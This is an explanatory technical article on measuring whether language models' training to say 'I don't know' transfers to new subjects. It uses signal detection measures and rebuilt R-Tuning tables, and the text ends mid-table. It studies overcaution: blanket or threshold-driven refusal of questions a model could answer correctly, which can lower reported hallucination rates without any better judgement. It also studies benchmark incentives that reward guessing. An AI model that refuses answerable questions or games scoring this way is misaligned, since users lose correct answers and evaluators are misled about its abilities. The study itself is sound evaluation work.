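# Telling genuine transfer of abstention from blanket refusal in out-of-domain tests

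## How models are trained to abstain and how transfer is usually tested

A language model learns from a large body of text how to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions. When it lacks a fact, it often produces a plausible false one, which researchers call a hallucination. Abstention means declining to answer instead, usually with some form of "I don't know". *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), also counts refusals of harmful requests as abstention. Here, the term covers only declining for lack of knowledge or information, and "refusal" means the same unless described as a safety refusal.

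Researchers can train a model to abstain on only some subjects, but people will ask it about others too. Researchers therefore also test for transfer, which is harder to measure than it seems. Transfer means that the training carries over to subjects it left out.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning teaches guessing

A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. In fine-tuning, developers then train it on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions paired with correct answers. Every question in such a set has an answer, but the model did not learn some of those answers in pretraining. Fine-tuning still trains it to give a definite name or date for those questions.

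Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a model learns from fine-tuning examples when nothing in its stored knowledge links the question to the answer. The model can reduce its training error on these examples only by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like and producing a similar one, which they call a "blind guess". To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They arranged the training set so that the target answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while those to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. The less familiar a held-out question was, the closer the model's predictions came to half B and half C.

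They repeated the experiment on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second model, which had been trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, gave that reply more often instead.

Training on unfamiliar facts can also make a model less accurate on questions it used to answer correctly. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S only on facts that were new to it, then tested it on questions that the original model had reliably got right. Accuracy on those questions was 95.6% when they stopped training early and 55.8% when they continued until the model had memorised its examples. Early stopping helps because a model learns unfamiliar facts slowly.

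Developers also encourage guessing when they tune models to score well on benchmarks. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

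### R-Tuning, step by step

The obvious remedy is to add "I don't know" to the training data where it is the appropriate answer. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) named this method refusal-aware instruction tuning in *R-Tuning*. They start with an ordinary set of questions and correct answers.

1. They put every training question to the pretrained model once.
2. They compare its reply with the correct answer. Questions it got right go into a "certain" set and the rest into an "uncertain" set.
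3. They rewrite the training examples so that each one shows which set it belongs to.
4. They fine-tune the model on the rewritten examples in the standard way, counting only its errors on the answer and on the words of certainty, not on the question.

The third step has two variants. The main one, padding, keeps the correct answer in every example and adds a question asking whether the model is sure, followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure". For example, if the model got Georgi Parvanov's country of citizenship wrong in step one, it now trains on "Bulgaria" followed by "I am unsure". The replacement variant, R-Tuning-R, swaps the correct answer in uncertain examples for one of sixteen stock refusals, such as "It is impossible to know".

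The choice between padding and replacement affects what an evaluator can measure. A model trained with padding always gives an answer and then, when prompted, adds whether it is sure. Zhang and colleagues combine the probability of its certainty expression with the probability of its answer into one confidence value per question, and an evaluator can set the threshold for refusal at any point on that scale. A model trained with replacement either answers or refuses, and when it refuses, the evaluator can't see what it would have answered. Zhang and colleagues preferred padding partly for that reason, and partly because replacement discards correct answers that the model could have learned from.

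Replacement has nonetheless remained common. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) used it as a baseline in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, and *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes R-Tuning itself as a replacement method. Prompts often encourage refusal too. The MMLU test prompt in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024), for example, tells the model to respond "I don't know" if it does not know the answer.

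The sorting in step two is rough because one attempt per question cannot separate knowledge from luck. On a four-option exam, a model guessing at random will get about a quarter of the questions right. The smallest model in the R-Tuning experiments, OpenLLaMA-3B, scored about 21% on the MMLU subjects used for training before any tuning, so its "certain" set there must have consisted largely of lucky guesses. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that sorts questions without using correct answers. They asked the model each question ten times, ranked the questions by how much the replies varied, and marked the more variable half "unsure". This fixes the share of "unsure" labels at 50%, regardless of how many questions the model can answer correctly.

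The method depends on sorting questions by familiarity, even if the sorting is rough. Kang and colleagues trained a third model on TriviaQA with as many "I don't know" labels as the second, but without tying them to unfamiliar questions. This model learned to refuse some of the time, but its behaviour did not change at all with familiarity.

Newer methods replace the fixed labels with rewards. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one, TruthRL, which gives the model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, the expected reward for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is higher than the reward for abstaining only when *p* is above one half. Kang and colleagues used +2, 0 and −3, which raises that threshold to 60%. When they penalized abstaining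 as heavily as an error, the model guessed at random on unfamiliar questions.

### The usual transfer test

Whatever the training method, researchers usually test transfer by training a model on some subjects and counting outcomes on others. Questions from the training subjects or datasets are in-domain, and all others are out-of-domain.

Zhang and colleagues tested transfer in two ways. The first split a single dataset by domain. Their version of ParaRel has 25,133 short factual questions (such as where someone was born or what field someone works in) in 31 domains. They treated the first 15 domains as in-domain, with 5,575 questions for training and 5,584 for testing, and used the 13,974 questions from the other 16 as the out-of-domain test. They divided the subjects of MMLU in the same way. They assigned domains by their order in the list, and nothing in the procedure made the two halves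 equally hard.

The second version trained the model on five datasets (ParaRel, MMLU, HotpotQA, and the fact-checking sets WiCE and FEVER) and tested it on a sixth, HaluEval-QA, which it had not seen. This may not be a harder test than the first version's. HotpotQA, WiCE and FEVER all supply a text with each question, so being "unsure" there has more to do with reading than with missing facts. HaluEval-QA also supplies a passage, and its sample question (which of two tennis players won more Grand Slam titles) closely resembles HotpotQA's (which of two magazines started first).

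Zhang and colleagues concluded from these experiments that refusal is a "meta-skill", an ability that does not depend on a particular task and that grows with training on several. The claim dates from 2023 and covers three small, long-superseded models, OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. Zhang and colleagues based it on the models' accuracy on the questions they answered, their average precision (a score for how well a model's confidence ranks its right answers above its wrong ones), and how often they refused questions that have no answer. They reported the share of questions answered only for the replacement variant, in an appendix.

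Others soon disagreed. Feng and colleagues tuned models to abstain on one dataset, tested them on another, and found that the ability transferred poorly. Wen and colleagues report that researchers are divided on whether abstention transfers. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) used the same kind of test, training models on TimeQA, a set of questions about time, and testing them on other kinds of questions. It also found abstention hard to transfer.

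### Three outcomes and a two-by-two table

When a model can abstain, each test question has a third possible outcome besides right and wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a set of short factual questions on which OpenAI grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's later post *Why language models hallucinate* reports the results for two of the company's 2025 models. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined the other 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%.

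Such counts give a model's coverage and selective accuracy. Coverage is the fraction of questions the model answers, or one minus its refusal rate. Selective accuracy is its accuracy on the questions it answers. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, coverage is 48% and selective accuracy is 22/48, or 46%. For o4-mini, they are 99% and 24%.

Those numbers don't show how many of the declined questions gpt-5-thinking-mini would have answered correctly. To find out, an evaluator needs to make a reference model answer every question. The reference model is commonly the same model before abstention training. A question is *known* if the reference model gets it right and *unknown* if it does not. Each question then falls into one of four cells, as in the following invented example with ten questions.

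| | Answered | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Unknown | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The model responded correctly to seven questions, answering four known ones and refusing three unknown ones. It twice made the familiar mistake of answering an unknown question. It also refused one question it could have answered, a loss that isn't counted as an error.

Five figures describe the table.

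| Figure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Known share, *k* | Fraction of the test set that is known | 5/10 = 0.5 |
| *H* | Answer rate on known questions | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| *F* | Answer rate on unknown questions | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| Coverage, *c* | Fraction of all questions answered | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| Selective accuracy | Fraction of answered questions that are correct | 4/6 = 0.67 |

*H* and *F* describe how the model chooses. The known share describes the test set, measured against the reference model. Coverage mixes the two:

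*c* = *kH* + (1 − *k*)*F*

With the numbers above, that is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Selective accuracy also mixes them, since it equals *kH*/*c*.

The formula for selective accuracy assumes that when the tuned model answers, it gives the same answers as the reference model. Fine-tuning breaks this assumption slightly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared TruthRL models with the models they were trained from, and subtracted the number of answers that training had made wrong from the number it had corrected. The net gain averaged about 5% of the questions answered. An abstention-trained model can therefore have higher selective accuracy partly because it answers better, even if it is no better at choosing what to refuse.

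Now suppose the model in the example gets ten questions from a subject outside its training and refuses seven of them instead of four. Real results show a similar pattern. On ParaRel, LLaMA-7B with replacement training answered 44% of in-domain questions but only 28% of out-of-domain ones. The model may be recognizing gaps in its knowledge of the new subject. The new questions may be harder, so that it knows fewer of the answers. Or the model may have become more reluctant to answer anything that looks unlike its training data, whether or not it knows the answer. Any of these would raise the refusal count, so a rise alone doesn't show which one happened.

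## Blanket refusal, a moved threshold and genuine transfer

Harder questions lower *k*, the share of questions the model knows, while changes in the model affect *H* and *F*, the rates at which it answers known and unknown questions respectively. These two rates distinguish blanket refusal, a moved threshold and genuine transfer.

### Blanket refusal

In blanket refusal, the choice to answer doesn't depend on whether the model knows the answer, so *H* = *F*. A model that answers a random 40% of questions counts as blanket refusal. So does a model that refuses every question containing a date, if it knows the answers to those questions as often as it knows the others.

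Blanket refusal leaves accuracy where it was. Write *a* for the shared answer rate:

coverage = *ka* + (1 − *k*)*a* = *a*

selective accuracy = *ka*/*a* = *k*

The known share *k* is also the accuracy the model would have if it answered everything. Refusing has removed right and wrong answers in the same proportion. When *H* and *F* differ, similar algebra gives the gain from refusing:

selective accuracy − *k* = *k*(1 − *k*)(*H* − *F*) / coverage

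On any test set with both known and unknown questions, selective accuracy therefore rises above *k* only if *H* is greater than *F*.

Blanket refusal can still improve a reported figure. A model that refuses at random makes fewer errors because it gives fewer answers. Zhang and colleagues point out in their study of TruthRL that this lowers the hallucination rate even though none of the model's decisions has improved.

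Even the layout of a prompt can cause refusals. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added an "Unknown" option to questions that models previously had to answer. Abstention rose sharply on some logic datasets, and it also rose when a random word replaced "Unknown". Refusals triggered by a random word probably have little to do with what the model knows.

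### A moved threshold

Suppose the model has some internal evidence about whether it knows an answer, and this evidence tends to be stronger on known questions. The model answers when the evidence exceeds a threshold, so raising the threshold lowers *H* and *F* together. The pairs of values from all thresholds form the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing only the threshold moves the model along this curve but doesn't change the curve itself. A model that refuses blanketly is on the diagonal, where *H* = *F*.

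In an invented case, half the questions are known. The evidence on unknown questions follows a bell curve, and the evidence on known questions follows the same curve shifted up by one standard deviation. The three thresholds are also spaced one standard deviation apart.

| Threshold | *H* | *F* | *H* − *F* | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 81% | 57% |
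| Middle | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 50% | 69% |
| High | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 19% | 82% |

Selective accuracy rises from 57% to 82%, although the evidence is the same in every row. An increase in selective accuracy can rule out blanket refusal without showing that a model has become better at separating the questions it would answer correctly from those it would get wrong.

### Genuine transfer

Genuine transfer requires training to improve the curve on out-of-domain questions, so that the trained model separates known from unknown better than the untrained model does at the same coverage. Comparing at the same coverage removes the effect in the table above. The comparison with the untrained model matters because models often have some of this ability before anyone trains them to abstain.

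An evaluator can score the untrained model's confidence in each of its answers and withhold the least confident ones until it answers the same share of questions as the trained model. The result depends heavily on how the evaluator measures confidence. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison for TruthRL across nine combinations of model and dataset. The untrained model had got 84.3% of the questions that the TruthRL models refused wrong. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the untrained model's answers according to the probability it gave their wording, only 59.5% of the withheld answers were wrong. The figure rose to 84.6% when they used semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Training therefore seems to improve the selection of questions to refuse by about 25 percentage points over answer probability, but not over semantic entropy.

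### Measuring discrimination and the threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, has standard measures for this. In its terms, a known question is a signal and "answer" is the response, which makes *H* the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. The simplest measure of discrimination is the difference between them:

*J* = *H* − *F*

Two others, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply to language models, are

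*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))/2

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. *d′* measures discrimination, and *c* measures the threshold, also called the criterion. A positive *c* means that the model is reluctant to answer. (Because *c* is the customary letter for the criterion, coverage appears as a word from here on.)

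Calculating *J* requires no assumptions about the evidence. *J* is zero in blanket refusal, and balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of question, is (1 + *J*)/2. But *J* changes when the threshold moves. In the table, it rises from 0.24 to 0.38 and then returns to 0.24. It would stay constant only if the curve were a straight line parallel to the diagonal.

*d′* stays constant when the threshold moves, provided the evidence on known and unknown questions follows two bell curves of equal width. In the invented case, *d′* is 1 in every row, while *c* goes from −1 to 0 to 1. AUROC doesn't assume bell curves, but it requires a confidence score for every question.

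The zero point of *c* is the midpoint between the two bell curves, and that midpoint depends on the questions. Dong and colleagues warn that values of *c* from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable. To tell whether training made the model stricter, the evaluator has to test it on the same questions before and after training, because a higher *c* on an out-of-domain test than on an in-domain one doesn't prove that it did. *d′* and *c* become infinite when a rate is 0 or 1. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, avoid this by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, so a model that answers all 200 known questions gets *H* = 200.5/201.

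The equal-width assumption is often wrong. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested it on three small models, using the probability each model gave to its own answer as the evidence. The assumption failed in every condition, with the evidence varying more for correct answers than for wrong ones. If the widths were equal, a plot of *z*(*H*) against *z*(*F*) would have a slope of 1. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the slope was 0.63 on TriviaQA and 0.58 on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries. When the slope is below 1, *d′* rises as a model becomes stricter, even if its curve has not moved.

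### One training method, two datasets

One experiment in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct by the standard replacement method on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, with four refusals for every answer. The in-domain test used other TriviaQA questions, and the out-of-domain test used Natural Questions.

The paper also reports the untrained model's results with an ordinary prompt, when it almost never refused to answer, and with an added instruction to say "I don't know" when it didn't know. Accuracy with the ordinary prompt serves as the known share *k*, as in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025). *H* is the share of correct answers divided by *k*, and *F* is the share of wrong answers divided by 1 − *k*.

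| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Refused | *H* | *F* | *J* | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, ordinary prompt | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 66.8% |
| TriviaQA, refusal prompt | 53.9% | 20.8% | 25.3% | 0.807 | 0.627 | 0.180 | 72.2% |
| TriviaQA, trained | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% | 0.680 | 0.398 | 0.282 | 77.5% |
| Natural Questions, ordinary prompt | 40.3% | 59.7% | 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 40.3% |
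| Natural Questions, refusal prompt | 31.1% | 38.6% | 30.3% | 0.772 | 0.647 | 0.125 | 44.6% |
| Natural Questions, trained | 17.2% | 25.6% | 57.2% | 0.427 | 0.429 | −0.002 | 40.2% |

On TriviaQA, the trained model refuses 41% of questions and its selective accuracy rises by almost 11 points. On Natural Questions, it can answer fewer questions correctly and refuses 57%. Its selective accuracy there is 40.2%, about what it would have had by answering everything. Answering a random 42.8% of questions would also have left 17.2% of all questions answered correctly and 25.6% incorrectly. The paper's summary score, which works out to *k* × *J*, falls from 18.8 on TriviaQA to −0.1 on Natural Questions. Someone who saw only the refusal rates might wrongly conclude that the model was detecting questions it couldn't answer.

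The untrained model, given only a prompt, had a higher *J* on Natural Questions (0.125), so by this measure the training removed some discrimination that the model already had.

These values of *H* and *F* again assume that training changed no answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If training made some correct answers wrong, the calculation counts those known questions as unknown questions that the model answered, and the true *J* is higher than the value in the table.

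Llama-2-7B-Chat had the same training and refused almost the same share of Natural Questions, 56%, but its results changed differently, in the pattern of a moved threshold. Compared with the untrained model under the refusal prompt, *H* fell from 0.71 to 0.55 and *F* fell from 0.55 to 0.39. *d′* hardly changed, from 0.44 to 0.41, while *c* rose from −0.33 to 0.07. Selective accuracy rose slightly, from 35.0% to 37.0%.

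A stricter threshold could explain the Llama 3 model's entire in-domain gain if refusals follow the same curve as answer probabilities. The model's *d′* on TriviaQA rose from 0.54 with the refusal prompt to 0.73 after training. A curve through the point for the refusal prompt, with the slope that Cacioli measured for this model on TriviaQA, gives *H* = 0.69 at the trained model's *F* of 0.40. The trained model's actual *H* was 0.68. A stricter threshold can't explain the loss on Natural Questions, where the same calculation predicts *H* = 0.66 and the trained model reached only 0.43.

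The Llama 2 results are cleaner evidence that the training can teach discrimination in-domain. On TriviaQA, the model answered 59% of questions under the refusal prompt and 60% after training, while its selective accuracy rose from 63.0% to 69.3%. A moved threshold can't produce that gain at nearly constant coverage, though better answers could account for part of it.

Another experiment in the paper looks a little more like genuine transfer. Llama 3 was trained on MMLU and tested on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science exam. The trained model answered 96% of the questions and got 83.1% of those right, while the untrained model with the refusal prompt answered 80% and got 81.9% right. The trained model was more accurate while answering more questions, but the difference in accuracy is so small that a few changed answers could explain it.

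### A threshold can transfer without discrimination

The Llama 2 result doesn't show that training on a threshold alone would carry over to new questions, because the training also aimed to teach discrimination. Dong and colleagues isolated the threshold in a related problem, deciding when to act rather than when to answer. Acting in their work often means using a tool.

The first example is When2Call, which tests whether a model calls a software tool when a request needs one. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini separated requests that needed the tool from those that didn't about equally well, with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most requests, including many that didn't need it. Gemma should therefore call the tool more often and Phi less often.

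Dong and colleagues then built FLIPACT, a set of 1,880 yes-or-no questions about simple physical situations. One question might describe a very dry room and ask whether using a humidifier would be wise, while a companion question asks the same about a dangerously wet room. A fixed rule scores every question on a common scale by how much closer the tool would bring things to normal. A model's sensitivity is how steeply its rate of answering Yes rises with the score, and its criterion is the score at which that rate passes one half.

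Next they moved the criterion of four open models without showing them any correct answers. In each model they found a direction in its internal activations that distinguished its own Yes replies from its No replies. Adding this direction made the model more likely to say Yes. They then trained an unaltered copy of each model to imitate the altered one on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. All four copies became more likely to act, though for one the shift was not quite statistically significant. Sensitivity did not change significantly in any of them, although for two models the data could not rule out a meaningful change.

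The shift also appeared on six outside benchmarks, which covered tool calls, missing information and planning. It was in the same direction in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that Dong and colleagues could score, but its size varied. On When2Call, *c* fell by 0.04 to 0.07, while on QuestBench, which tests whether a problem contains enough information to solve, it fell by 0.55 to 1.97. On five of the benchmarks, they could also measure how well each model ranked the examples, regardless of threshold. That measure changed by at most 0.012 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

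*d′* was less reliable. For Qwen3-8B on QuestBench, it rose by 0.72 even though the ranking got very slightly worse. Because the two bell curves had unequal widths, the large change in threshold looked like a gain in discrimination.

Balanced accuracy rose by up to six points whenever a model had initially been too reluctant to act. When a model had been too ready to act, it usually fell by up to four points or stayed about the same, though in one case it fell by almost ten.

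Dong and colleagues also trained the same four models on the correct answers. This improved discrimination on FLIPACT, and accuracy on the held-out questions rose by 17 to 24 points. The shift in threshold transferred to the outside benchmarks without the gain in discrimination. The changes there went in different directions for different models, and training on shuffled answers produced changes of similar size.

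These experiments pushed models toward acting, the opposite of abstention training, and tested judgement about situations more than factual knowledge. Part of the shift was only a preference for the word "Yes". When Dong and colleagues reworded the FLIPACT questions so that "No" meant act, most of the shift reversed. To see whether anything else had transferred, they trained two more copies to imitate a model whose only change was a higher probability of saying "Yes". On the two benchmarks without a "Yes" answer, these copies moved less than the originals, though one still showed half to three quarters of the shift. Training on thousands of repetitions of "I don't know" could similarly make that phrase more likely everywhere.

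Prompts also tend to move the threshold more than they change discrimination. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's study of safety refusals in 13 models, more explicit instructions made the models readier to refuse but didn't reliably improve how well they separated unsafe requests from safe ones. *Represented but misread* (2026) also found that attempts to bias the judgements of open models mainly moved the threshold. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), removing cautionary language from a prompt cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%. With either prompt, models in all eight test conditions abstained more often on questions they got wrong than on those they got right. That rules out blanket refusal, but it doesn't show that discrimination stayed the same.

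Threshold and discrimination don't always change independently. When Cacioli told models to be conservative, the threshold moved only slightly and discrimination fell. Successive versions of a model can also differ in either one. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether AI agents recognize when not to act, and found that a new generation of DeepSeek was more willing to act but had almost the same discrimination (*d′* was 1.27 before and 1.32 after). Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, *d′* rose from 1.37 to 1.78. A single refusal rate can't distinguish these two kinds of change, so there is good reason to report discrimination and willingness to answer separately, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) does.

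### Is a useful threshold shift a kind of transfer?

A moved threshold can be useful. On Natural Questions, compared with the refusal prompt, training cut Llama 2's wrong answers from 38.6% to 27.6% of all questions and reduced its right answers by only 4.6 points. That is an improvement for a user who minds an error as much as they value a correct answer. Because the dataset was outside the training, one could reasonably call this transfer. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) uses shifts in *c* to measure how sensitive a system is to uncertainty and risk.

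It is less clear whether such a shift requires training. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that raising the confidence threshold stated in the prompt from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rates of eight open models by less than five points. If instructions barely move a model's threshold, training that does move it adds something that prompting does not. But *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that abstention did respond to the stated threshold, as well as to the model's own confidence. An evaluator can also apply a threshold outside the model, without instructions, and withhold answers with low confidence. That threshold stays adjustable, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when they retrained the model with different rewards for abstaining.

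The argument from usefulness would also count blanket refusal as transfer. If a model gains one point for each right answer and loses one for each wrong answer, Llama 3 scores −19.4 per hundred Natural Questions when it answers everything and −8.4 after training, although its refusals there were no better than random. A model that refused every question would score zero, which is better than both. The benefit also depends on the starting point. In FLIPACT, the same kind of shift helped reluctant models but usually had no effect on the others or hurt them.

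There is a better argument for counting some threshold shifts. Suppose a model would get 80% of history questions and 20% of chemistry questions right if it answered them all. It actually answers 90% of the history questions and 30% of the chemistry questions, choosing at random within each subject. Taken separately, each subject shows blanket refusal. If we pool equal numbers of questions from both, *H* is 0.78 and *F* is 0.42. The model's refusals don't separate the chemistry questions it would get right from the ones it would get wrong, but it refuses more often in the subject where it would get more wrong. This crude self-knowledge is useful to anyone asking questions in both subjects.

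A stricter threshold in chemistry counts as self-knowledge only if the model is stricter because it knows less chemistry. It might instead be stricter with any question that looks unlike its abstention training data. To tell these apart, an evaluator could test a third subject that was also absent from that data but that the model knows well. A model that refuses just as often there is reacting to unfamiliar questions, whether or not it knows the answers. If it refuses less often there, its caution is still best reported as a shift in threshold between subjects. The term "genuine transfer" should be kept for a model that can also separate questions it can answer from those it can't within a new subject.

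## How harder questions raise the refusal rate

A model that mostly declines questions it can't answer correctly will decline more often on a harder test, even if its criteria for declining haven't changed.

### Refusals and the known share

A model refuses a fraction 1 − *H* of the known questions and a fraction 1 − *F* of the unknown ones. Weighting each fraction by its share of the test set gives

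refusal rate = *k*(1 − *H*) + (1 − *k*)(1 − *F*)

which simplifies to

refusal rate = 1 − *F* − *kJ*

If *H* and *F* stay fixed, a ten-point fall in the known share therefore adds 10 × *J* points to the refusal rate, or four points for a model with *J* = 0.4. Blanket refusal has a *J* of zero, so its refusal rate is the same on easy and hard sets.

The invented model from the first section answered 80% of known questions and 40% of unknown ones. Here are the same model's results on three test sets.

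| Known share | Refusal rate | Selective accuracy | Refusals that fall on unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 28% | 89% | 43% |
| 50% | 40% | 67% | 75% |
| 20% | 52% | 33% | 92% |

The refusal rate nearly doubles from the first row to the last. Over-refusal doesn't explain the increase, because the model refuses one known question in five throughout. Nor does the model get better at recognizing gaps in its knowledge. The last column shows a larger share of justified refusals on the hard set only because that set contains fewer known questions to refuse by mistake.

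With *H* and *F* fixed, the formula also limits the refusal rate to between 1 − *H* and 1 − *F*, or 20% and 60% for this model. In the first section, the model refused seven out of ten questions from a new subject. That could be chance with only ten questions, but if it refused 70% of a large set, harder questions alone could not be the reason. The refusal rate is at its upper limit when *k* is zero, as in the sets of unanswerable questions on which Zhang and colleagues tested R-Tuning. The refusal rate on those sets measures 1 − *F* and gives no information about *H*.

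### Splitting the difference between two test sets

Demographers face the same problem with death rates. A town with many retired people can have a higher death rate than its neighbour even if people of each age are equally healthy in both. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method that splits the difference between two overall rates into a part due to the make-up of the populations and a part due to the rates within each group. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) set out the method in modern notation in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*.

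For refusals, the two groups are known and unknown questions. With 1 for the in-domain set and 2 for the out-of-domain set, the rise in the refusal rate is exactly

(*k*₁ − *k*₂)*J*₁ + *k*₂(*H*₁ − *H*₂) + (1 − *k*₂)(*F*₁ − *F*₂)

The first term is how much the refusal rate would have risen if the known share had changed but the model had kept its in-domain *H* and *F*. The other two terms come from changes in behaviour, as the model refuses more of the known questions and more of the unknown ones.

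This version changes the known share first and the behaviour second. The opposite order gives slightly different parts but the same total. Kitagawa avoided the choice by averaging the weights of the two populations.

### An easier set lowers the refusal rate

An out-of-domain test can also be easier than the in-domain one. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct with standard replacement training on MMLU refused 14.5% of the in-domain questions and 4.4% of those on ARC-Challenge, the out-of-domain science exam. This gap alone doesn't show that the training made the model more likely to refuse only on MMLU.

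But before training, the model got 66.8% of the MMLU questions right and 80.6% of the ARC-Challenge ones, so refusals should have fallen anyway. If we assume, as in the previous section, that training changed no answers, we can estimate *H* as 0.96 and *F* as 0.65 on MMLU. A model with those rates would refuse 10.3% of the ARC-Challenge questions. The difference in the known share therefore accounts for about 4 of the 10 points.

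The rest comes from the model's behaviour, and most of it is not an improvement. The model answered 84% of the unknown questions on ARC-Challenge, compared with 65% on MMLU, and *J* fell from 0.31 to 0.15.

A rougher argument avoids that estimate's assumption about changed answers. An easier test set lowers refusals the most if every refusal on MMLU was on an unknown question. Even then, the rate on ARC-Challenge would be 8.5%, nearly twice the model's actual rate. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the same reasoning gives a minimum of 13.5%, but its rate fell from 15.9% to 6.1%. Easier questions explain only part of the drop for both models, and the rest came from a change in their behaviour.

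### Rebuilding R-Tuning's tables

The R-Tuning experiments allow a better calculation. For the replacement variant, Zhang and colleagues published the share of questions that each tuned model answered, along with the untuned base model's accuracy on those questions and on the whole test set. These three numbers are enough to fill in the two-by-two table. Both accuracies are the base model's, so it doesn't matter whether training changed any answers.

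For example, on the in-domain half of ParaRel, the tuned LLaMA-7B answered 44.11% of the questions, and the base model got 72.23% of those right. Multiplying the two gives 31.9% of all questions as known and answered. The base model got 37.79% of the whole set right, which leaves 5.9% known and refused. The shares of unknown questions answered and refused follow by subtraction. The cells of this table and all the *H*, *F* and *J* values below are calculated from the published figures and do not appear in the R-Tuning paper.

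| LLaMA-7B, % of all questions | In-domain, answered | In-domain, refused | Out-of-domain, answered | Out-of-domain, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 31.9 | 5.9 | 17.7 | 16.7 |
| Unknown | 12.2 | 50.0 | 10.4 | 55.2 |
| Total | 44.1 | 55.9 | 28.1 | 71.9 |

The refusal rate was 16 points higher out-of-domain than in-domain. The share of questions the model knew fell only from 37.8% to 34.4%, which accounts for about 2 of those points. Refusing more known questions accounts for about 11, and refusing more unknown questions for less than 3. (With Kitagawa's averaged weights, the three contributions are 1.7, 11.9 and 2.5 points.) The model refused about 330 of the 2,110 questions it knew in-domain and about 2,340 of the 4,810 it knew out-of-domain.

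*H* fell from 0.84 to 0.51, while *F* fell only from 0.20 to 0.16, and *J* fell from 0.65 to 0.36. *d′* also fell, from 1.86 to 1.04, so a stricter threshold was not the only change. If the slope is below 1, as Cacioli found for other models, a stricter threshold alone would have raised *d′*.

The tuned model was still useful at choosing which out-of-domain questions to answer. The base model was right on 34% of all these questions and on 63% of those the tuned model chose to answer. The tuned model got 70% of those same questions right, so most of the gain came from selection and a little came from better answers.

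The same calculation gives these values for all three models and both datasets, with the in-domain value before each arrow and the out-of-domain value after it.

| Dataset and model | Known share | Refusal rate | *H* | *F* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, OpenLLaMA-3B | 36.2% → 30.2% | 55.4% → 59.2% | 0.88 → 0.63 | 0.20 → 0.31 | 0.68 → 0.32 |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-7B | 37.8% → 34.4% | 55.9% → 71.9% | 0.84 → 0.51 | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.65 → 0.36 |
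| ParaRel, LLaMA-13B | 41.5% → 34.5% | 56.0% → 69.8% | 0.83 → 0.60 | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.67 → 0.46 |
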